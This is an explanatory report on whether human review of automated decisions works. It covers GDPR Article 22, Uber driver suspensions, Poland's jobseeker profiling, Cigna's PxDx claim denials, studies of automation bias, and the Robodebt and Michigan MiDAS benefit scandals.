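The Amsterdam court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, which makes it even harder to find out how a decision was made. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

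The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap for systems it classes as high-risk. People can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how many overseers an organisation must have.

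Article 22 also does not specify how many staff must be available to intervene, how quickly they must act or how carefully they must review a decision. Under the GDPR's general rules, an organisation has one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, and can lawfully take two more if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary. A review that takes three months is of little use to someone whose rent depends on the outcome. The Dutch authority did address the quality of review in draft guidance in 2025, saying that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land.

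For drivers, the EU has since adopted more specific rules. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until December 2026 to put the directive into national law; Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive* gives the same deadline for the directive's rules on employment status. "Enough people" is vague, but it gives a regulator a reason to ask about staffing, which Article 22 does not. No comparable EU rule covers benefit claimants or bank customers in general.

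In a Dutch collective action brought in 2026, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (an extract from the summons) argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each trip. Economists working for the claimants estimate provisionally that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The court has yet to test these figures. Uber's software makes these decisions too often for an employee to realistically approve each one, so if the claim succeeds, Uber would have to fit within one of Article 22's exceptions or change how the system works. A useful human review would probably have to cover a driver's pay over several weeks.

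Organisations can afford to offer the right to human intervention partly because few people are likely to use it. They do not have to publish how many requests they receive, so the evidence is indirect. A survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had the right. The SCHUFA case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

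Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applications a year, and a proper review takes half an hour. If 1% of those applicants ask for a review, the lender needs 500 hours of work, or about a third of one employee's year. If 20% ask, it needs 10,000 hours, or about six employees. AI that writes appeals in minutes could push the share who ask from 1% towards 20%, and some complaint bodies have already seen similar increases.

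Enforcement came too late to act as a fallback for the French drivers. A driver who lost access to the app in 2018 waited eight years for the authority's decision and may wait years more for the appeal. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action to seek damages.

### Whether a large fine changes the incentive

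A fine can still do good if it persuades other companies to employ reviewers before anything goes wrong. If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, the Uber fine would have paid for about 2,750 reviewers throughout the five years in question. Even a company that saw only a 1% chance of such a fine could justify spending up to €8 million to avoid it, and an hour of human review before closing an account costs very little by comparison.

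The argument depends on how likely a fine is. PPC Land cites figures showing that Dutch regulators imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, the expected cost of an €825 million fine is about €250,000, enough to pay four reviewers for a year. The rate covers cases of every kind and size, so a large company with organised opponents probably faces a much higher risk. But announced fines are also uncertain. An analysis from May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. Uber is contesting three fines.

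The authority found no human involvement at all, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. A cautious company might respond to the fine by hiring skilled reviewers and giving them time, while another might just add an approval button and someone to press it. The fine gives companies a financial reason to do at least the latter, but only the threat of a close look at what reviewers do, like the one in Amsterdam in 2023, gives them a financial reason to do more.

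Uber changed its practice before the fine, so the fine cannot have caused the change, though the complaint and the lawsuits may have.

### Two attempts to loosen the rule

As Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which permit most solely automated decisions subject to safeguards.

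The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The employee with 96 seconds per account would not meet the standard for reviewers in the ICO's draft guidance, unless the cases were very simple. The government could also raise or lower the legal standard by specifying in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

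Under the British rules, Uber could have let software suspend drivers, provided that it used no sensitive data, told them about the decision and let them contest it before a human. A regulator would have had to examine how well the appeals desk worked. The British approach therefore relies more on the human fallback channel but, like the EU's, sets no staffing level. It is better than the EU's in one respect, because the right to human intervention applies whether the organisation relied on a contract, consent or legislation, so it can cover a benefit claimant as well as a bank customer.

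The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would have turned Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. The three exceptions and the right to human intervention would have remained, but a company relying on the contract exception could have automated a decision even if a human could have made it just as well. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under that text. Uber could have argued that suspending drivers was necessary to perform its contracts with them, and a workable human alternative would no longer have defeated the argument.

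The proposal would have mattered most to organisations that still have enough staff to decide cases by hand, because the current necessity test is hardest for them to meet. Compromise texts in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, dropped the change. The 2016 wording remains in force.

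## Reviewers who rarely disagree: Poland's jobseeker profiling and Cigna's claim denials

When London drivers sued Uber, the Amsterdam appeal court wanted evidence that the company's reviewers had made a difference. Organisations rarely publish such evidence, but there are two partial exceptions. Poland's labour ministry counted how often job centre staff corrected a scoring system, and journalists obtained records of how fast doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused claims. In both cases, a trained person formally made the final decision.

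### How Poland sorted the unemployed

From 2014, Polish job centres scored unemployed people on 24 questions. The computer already held eight of the answers, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. A job counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and chose the closest answers from fixed lists. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and used the totals to place the person in one of three profiles.

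Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe what help people in each profile could get. Profile I, for those with the best job prospects, gave access to a limited range of help, including subsidies to start a business. Profile II gave access to the widest range of services. People in profile III, whose prospects the software rated lowest, could not use any of the regular programmes, and most job centres offered them hardly anything else. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gives the shares of people in profiles I, II and III as 2%, 65% and 33%.

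Nobody could appeal against a profile. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the lists of answers so that people could not game the system, and some of the jobseekers the researchers interviewed did not know which profile they had. The only human fallback was therefore the counsellor, who could replace the computer-assigned profile with another.

Counsellors used that power in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take the figure from a 2015 ministry report, so it covers at most the scheme's first year and a half. Later research found a higher share, though still below 4%. Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. But the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and changing 0.58% of their profiles would mean only one or two changes.

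### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

Accepting the computer's profile took no effort, but to change it, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time for this, as the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds per question.

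Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Some instead chose answers that would influence the result. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought employers objected to their lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Niklas reports that some staff adjusted profiles to suit the unemployed person, while many treated the computer's answer as final.

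The official override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. But this hidden influence was a poor safeguard. Nobody could check it, and a homeless person whom a counsellor steered into profile III lost access to most of the help available.

The counsellors had good reasons to disagree more often. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the data about unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. The ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, then quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It expected this to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, although nothing about those people had changed.

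The Polish government withdrew profiling in 2019 because of a fault in the legislation. In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law let job centres use personal data without proper safeguards. The tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data in a statute instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation.

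### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses software to compare the test or treatment on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated Cigna's claim denials using internal records and interviews with former staff, who said that medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the directors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

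Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A doctor who works 320 hours in two months could finish in less than a third of that time at the faster speed, but the slower speed would require 78 doctors. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about five years.

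The doctor who developed the system, Alan Muney, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said the traditional process, in which a nurse screened a claim before a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without reviewing them, but PxDx made them cheap to deny.

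Cigna might still have been able to afford a short review. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review would cost $12.50, less than a tenth of the saving.

Nick van Terheyden, the patient at the centre of ProPublica's report, is a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. In one of its documents, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

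### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and the refusals made up less than 1% of all claims. Patients had already received the treatment, and most would face no extra cost because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. Doctors could also resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code. The company described the software as simple sorting technology that involved no algorithms or AI, and said medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match.

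These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 refusals were the 6% of checked claims that the software did not pay automatically, the software checked about five million claims in those two months. Patients had no need of a reviewer for 94% of the checked claims, and the 1.2 seconds applies only to the rest. Resubmission is probably a quick remedy if a doctor entered the wrong code, but it helps little if the patient needs the test for an unusual reason.

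The two accounts conflict over whether the medical directors reviewed anything. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx denials. Cigna's statement does not include how long a review takes or how often a medical director decides to pay after all, so its override rate is unknown.

### The lawsuits and the state laws

Six patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the system. The judge rejected a reading that would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported. He was ruling on whether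 the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so nobody has yet proved in court what the doctors did.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. By then, the court had dismissed all claims by three patients, and a fourth withdrew in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The remaining two want to represent a larger class of patients. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), written arguments on whether they can do so would run until March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica reported. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

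Several states have responded by regulating the reviewer. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas's Senate Bill 815 has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona's House Bill 2175 most directly addresses the practice at issue in the Cigna case. From July 2026, it requires a medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds individually and exercise independent judgement.

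None of these laws sets a minimum time per claim, so a regulator would have to show that a quick signature was not a review. The laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even when a company like Cigna processes the claims.

### What an override rate leaves open

Poland's 0.58% override rate, like the 1% in the earlier example of stopped payments, could come from either careful or careless reviewers. If reviewers never change a correct output, the override rate is the share of outputs that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The Polish software could have been wrong in 0.6% of cases, with counsellors catching nearly every error, or in 20%, with counsellors catching 3% of them. The flaws in the Polish formula make the second explanation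 more plausible, but that evidence comes from examining the software, not from the override rate.

A high override rate is no proof of quality either, since reviewers may be replacing correct outputs with their own mistakes.

Time records can show that a review was inadequate, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whatever the override rate. But a long average review time proves little, because a reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

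### Testing whether review is real

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose it adds 100 files with known errors to the normal queue, and reviewers catch 60. They probably catch about 60% of similar real errors, give or take ten percentage points. If their override rate is 0.58%, the software is then wrong in about 1% of cases. If they catch only three of the planted errors and have the same override rate, the software may be wrong in about 19% of cases.

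The planted files must look like real ones, and the errors must resemble those the software makes. A file with an obviously impossible date of birth tests very little. Reviewers must not know which files are planted, and somebody has to remove those files before they affect a real person. The test should also include correct files that look suspicious, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything.

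In a blind second review, a second person decides a random sample of real cases without seeing what the software or the first reviewer concluded, and the organisation then examines the disagreements. Cigna could do this with 300 randomly chosen denials. If a careful second review found no errors among them, the true error rate would very likely be below 1%. At five minutes per file, the review would take 25 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for all 300,000 denials. Even at half an hour per file, it would take 150 hours.

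This test works only when a decision has a defensible right answer. Two doctors can usually check whether a patient's file supports testing for vitamin D deficiency, but two Polish counsellors could agree on a jobseeker's profile without either knowing whether it would help the person find work. For decisions like profiling, the organisation would also have to track what happened to people afterwards.

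Appeals can reveal errors with little extra work, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. A congressional letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals of prior authorisation, a separate process in which the insurer decides before treatment. Suppose that 5% of the 300,000 PxDx denials led to appeals and that 80% of those succeeded. The appeals would expose 12,000 errors, or 4% of all denials. The error rate among the other 285,000 would remain unknown, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some with equally strong cases pay the bill to avoid the trouble. The results also depend on who decides the appeals, and van Terheyden lost his first one.

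### Experiments on human oversight

In experiments, researchers can control which outputs are wrong, so it is easier to see what reviewers miss. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest such experiments, in which 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected them.

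If professionals accept fair and discriminatory recommendations equally often, their override rate cannot show whether the system discriminates. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override. Telling people to watch for errors may therefore achieve little unless the employer also explains which errors matter and accepts the cost of correcting them.

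Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people trust advice more because it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, in which participants followed advice from either source more readily when it fit a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

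The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, oversight can improve when staff know how a system has failed, though the experiment cannot show how long this alertness lasts. Comparing algorithmic advice with advice from human experts also cannot show whether participants trusted both too much.

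In a more recent study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Half saw ordinary suggestions, while the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The sample was small and the patients were fictional, but the doctors still missed some of the errors despite their training and more than 12 minutes per case.

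Experiments like these mostly measure individual judgement. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish scheme, examines the conditions in which people exercise it, grouping the influences on counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A counsellor who spots an error may still leave it uncorrected because of a long queue and scrutiny from the ministry. An experiment without those pressures could overestimate how well the same person would perform at work.

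### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Reviewers who always work with AI may also become worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths.

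The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole fall. After AI was introduced, the centres did not randomly choose which patients were examined without it, and those patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors also performed many more examinations in the second period, which could have made them more tired or hurried. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades.

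Finding a small growth on a moving image is also very different from reading a benefit file. The doctor has to notice it within seconds, whereas a caseworker can reread a document and look up a rule. The study makes loss of skill among caseworkers more plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be. An organisation could measure this by regularly giving staff cases without the software's answer and tracking their accuracy. This would also provide blind second reviews and help staff stay in practice.

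### Ben Green's objection and the case for better design

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if people often fail to catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan draws on 41 policies to argue that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the output.

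The Polish scheme fits much of Green's argument. The ministry could describe profiling as advice because a counsellor made the final choice, but the counsellor had only a few minutes to decide and had to give reasons only for disagreeing with the profile. Cigna likewise cited its medical directors when it defended PxDx, though Green's argument was not directed at private companies.

Green wants algorithms to be supervised. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the proposal to democratic review. This would move much of the responsibility from the caseworker to the people who decide to buy the system.

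Lazcoz and de Hert agree that human intervention alone is insufficient, but believe organisations can make human review work if they design it properly. They propose using the GDPR's data protection impact assessments, in which organisations examine the risks of handling personal data, to evaluate the human role before a system starts and throughout its use. Organisations would then have to show that their reviewers have real influence.

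In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking them to decide for themselves first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer who chooses software by staff satisfaction may pick a design that does less to prevent it.

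The Spanish data protection authority offers more detailed criteria in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. They apply to the reviewer and to the conditions of the job:

- **Competence** means the authority to change the outcome. A prison officer who passes on a computer's prediction of reoffending, but cannot alter it or the judge's decision, does not have it.
- **Preparation and training** cover both the subject and the system. A doctor who reviews an automated diagnosis needs the relevant medical specialty and an understanding of what the software can and cannot do.
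- **Independence and diligence** require freedom from pressure to agree, such as a limit on the number of challenges or a penalty for making them. The organisation also has to keep checking that reviewers do their job carefully, and may need more than one reviewer.
- **Means** include the information, tools and time to judge each case, and a chance to intervene before the decision takes effect.

As an example of time pressure, the authority describes a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which would mean reading and analysing 21 pages a minute.

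By these criteria, the Polish counsellors had the authority to change a profile but too little time, and having to record justifications discouraged them from doing so. Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors, but according to former colleagues, they lacked both the time and the patient's file. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The company said they had no incentive to deny claims, but such scorecards can still encourage speed.

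An outsider can check several of these conditions before a system starts by asking for the expected number of cases and the number of reviewers. Finding out whether the reviewers catch errors requires a trial with planted errors or blind second reviews. An impact assessment with such a trial would satisfy part of Green's demand for evidence. He would still want the agency to justify using the algorithm, since even excellent reviewers could not have fixed a Polish formula designed to fill quotas.

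## Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system: more automated accusations than staff could check

The Polish counsellors and Cigna's medical directors had a chance to stop a wrong decision before it took effect. Staff had little chance to do so under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, or Michigan's MiDAS, which automatically accused people of benefit fraud from 2013 to 2015. In both systems, staff usually looked at an accusation only if the accused person replied and managed to reach someone.

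Neither system used modern AI, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. They are relevant because both agencies automated adverse decisions without adding enough staff to handle the responses. Automation let the agencies make accusations with almost no human work, but answering an accusation took as much human time as before.

### How averaging produced false debts

Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, pays many benefits fortnightly. By law, the amount depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the income the person had declared, the software treated the person as overpaid.

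In an invented and simplified example, a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. She reports all of this correctly and owes nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, someone earning $1,000 would qualify for only $50. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $5,850 in total. Centrelink could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $6,435.

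Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, which people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to have. Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, acknowledged in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that averaging could also favour the claimant. He asked the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, how often averaging made debts too large or too small, but the department had never modelled this.

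The government had reason to know the method was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with benefits law. The proposal sent to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

### From 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

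Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. According to Glenn, this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could use an average only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

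Robodebt dropped the inquiries to employers and left claimants to prove what they had earned. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. It had previously investigated that many cases in a year. It expected to carry out about 783,000 checks in 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number.

The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. If an old-style investigation took five hours, investigating them all would have occupied about 2,900 people for a year and cost roughly $290 million, at $100,000 per person. That is well below the $1.1 billion the government expected to recover from these cases, so on its own forecast it could have afforded to check them properly. But the forecast was probably far too high. The Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment,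 and that the 20,000 cases staff had already investigated each year had probably yielded most of the money. Careful checks of the remaining cases would have found many people who owed little or nothing.

### Letters without a phone number

The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would reply online. It also told compliance officers to direct callers to the website. People had 21 days to respond, though they could ask for more time. Some needed payslips from more than five years earlier, but the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months.

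If a person didn't reply, the software used the average. The department could have predicted this would happen often, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 trials. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts calculated from averages. Some had never received the letter. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, estimated that over 6,500 people first heard of their debt from a debt collector, according to *Communicating with Centrelink*, part of a 2017 Australian Senate report.

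Failure to respond was also poor evidence of an overpayment. The department told the same inquiry that it had sent 300,000 reminders the previous year for another of its payments. About 65,000 people did not respond and received a debt, but 21,000 of them turned out to owe nothing because they had met all the conditions and just not told the department.

Replying could be just as risky. The letters asked people to "confirm" their income, so a casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S confirmed a correct annual total. The software averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

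Without the compliance number, people called Centrelink's general lines. The Australian National Audit Office reports that the average speed of answer there was 15 minutes and 44 seconds in 2016–17, only 35 seconds longer than the year before and within the 16-minute target. Robodebt may have affected the phones more than that small increase indicates, because Centrelink gave some callers a busy signal when too many were trying to get through, and the average did not account for callers who hung up. Unlike the office in the worked example, an office that blocks calls can keep its average steady however many people need help. The department had earlier estimated that cutting the average to five minutes would require 1,000 more staff and over $100 million a year.

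A 2016 review of the department's phone services found that even when callers got through, staff transferred or failed to resolve 25–30% of calls. The department recruited and reassigned people to support Robodebt, but Glenn thought it had put too few on the phones and had not prepared them adequately. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the department hired short-term employees who lacked the expertise to handle the inquiries.

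The case of a woman whom Glenn calls Ms H shows how contact with staff and even a review could fail to correct an error. The software had spread her pay from one job over a full year, though she had left in November 2010, and she received a debt of $5,874.53. In November 2016, she uploaded her bank statements and employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded payment. When she called Centrelink, staff sent her back to the website, and another officer told her that without payslips and proof of leaving, there was nothing she could do. In January 2017, a reassessment reduced the debt to zero. Centrelink's own records already showed that she had left, because it had checked with the employer in December 2010.

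The result often changed substantially once someone with the right knowledge examined a case. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, from the same Senate report, describes one man whose debt fell from $3,000 to $50 and a pensioner whose $7,000 debt disappeared. These are selected complaints, but they show that staff could correct a debt, at least for people who persisted.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

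Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had been under pressure to catch more fraud. In 2011, the state auditor found that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In October 2013, the agency replaced its 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The new system cost $47 million, and a state report described it as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

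MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether those who had received them had committed fraud. When it flagged a possible problem, it sent the person a questionnaire, and failing to answer in time could lead to a finding of fraud. This was a more serious accusation than Robodebt's, because people can be overpaid by mistake, but fraud requires intent, which an unanswered questionnaire doesn't show. FOX 17 (2016) found innocent people who had been fined tens of thousands of dollars.

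Officials later re-examined the computer's fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) puts the number of victims between October 2013 and August 2015 at 20,000 or more, while Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) gives up to 40,000.

Appeals had pointed to the same problem. Only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld in the appeals the state auditor examined. As with Cigna's appeals, that could not establish the error rate for everyone accused, but an agency that loses more than nine appeals in ten has good reason to check its other decisions.

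Many of the accused never appealed. The auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing on time. Phone service was also slow to improve, and in February 2020 the auditor was still criticising how the agency had handled calls in 2018 and 2019.

### Whether better phones would have prevented the harm

Robodebt used an unlawful rule, imposed a burden of proof that many claimants could not meet, and made it hard to reach staff. Michigan's MiDAS system had similar faults, including a method that wrongly identified fraud in most cases. Better-staffed phones would have directly addressed only the difficulty of reaching staff.

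A trained officer could have cancelled the woman's false $5,850 debt in one call if she had kept her payslips. If her payslips were gone and her employer had closed, the officer would also have needed the time and authority to look for other evidence. If the letter had gone to an old address, she would not have known to call. At the contact rate in the 2015 trials, about 60% of people would not have made contact, so even a perfect phone line would have left them with whatever debt income averaging produced.

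Between July 2015 and the launch of Robodebt's online system, staff manually investigated about 100,000 discrepancies using the new approach. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could hear their explanation and enter the right figures. The department still relied on tax office data to raise debts against people who did not respond. The working human channel therefore helped the people who used it but did not make the rule lawful for anyone else.

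The department improved the channel in early 2017. It added the phone number to its letters (though on the second page), sent the first letters by registered post and tried to call people who did not respond. It also redesigned the website after testing it with users and agreed to assess more disputed cases by hand. These changes probably spared many people a false debt, but the department went on using averages for almost three more years.

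Better phone support would therefore have prevented some of the harm and shortened much of the rest. It would also have been fairly cheap. If 40% of the people who received 20,000 letters a week had called, and each call had taken an hour, the department would have needed about 280 trained staff. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $28 million a year, while the government expected Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Investigating the cases of people who did not call or could not find their records would have been the expensive part, and Robodebt had removed that work.

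A better phone line might have prolonged the scheme by satisfying the people most able to complain. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to judge an automated system by how well it treats those who get through. To learn whether the rule was wrong, the department needed to investigate a random sample of cases, including some where nobody had replied. Glenn suggested such a test in April 2017.

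### Tribunals and courts as the last human channel

People who could not persuade Centrelink to change a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose independent members could replace a federal agency's decision with their own. From 2017, some members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income.

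A human decision-maker normally corrects one case at a time, which cannot keep up with 20,000 letters a week. But Robodebt applied the same rule to everybody, so one ruling that the rule was unlawful could have resolved every debt that depended on it. The department instead applied each ruling only to the person who had won it. Other claimants could not easily use the rulings themselves, because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-stage decisions on benefits.

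The Ombudsman was better placed to deal with the whole scheme, and his office had the skill and independence to review it. Glenn's investigation led to better letters and more help for claimants, but he also concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department, and that the system complied with the law. Officials had misled his office about the legal advice, and it could not judge evidence they hid from it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It judged both to be serious corrupt conduct, but there was not enough admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared the other four people it had investigated.

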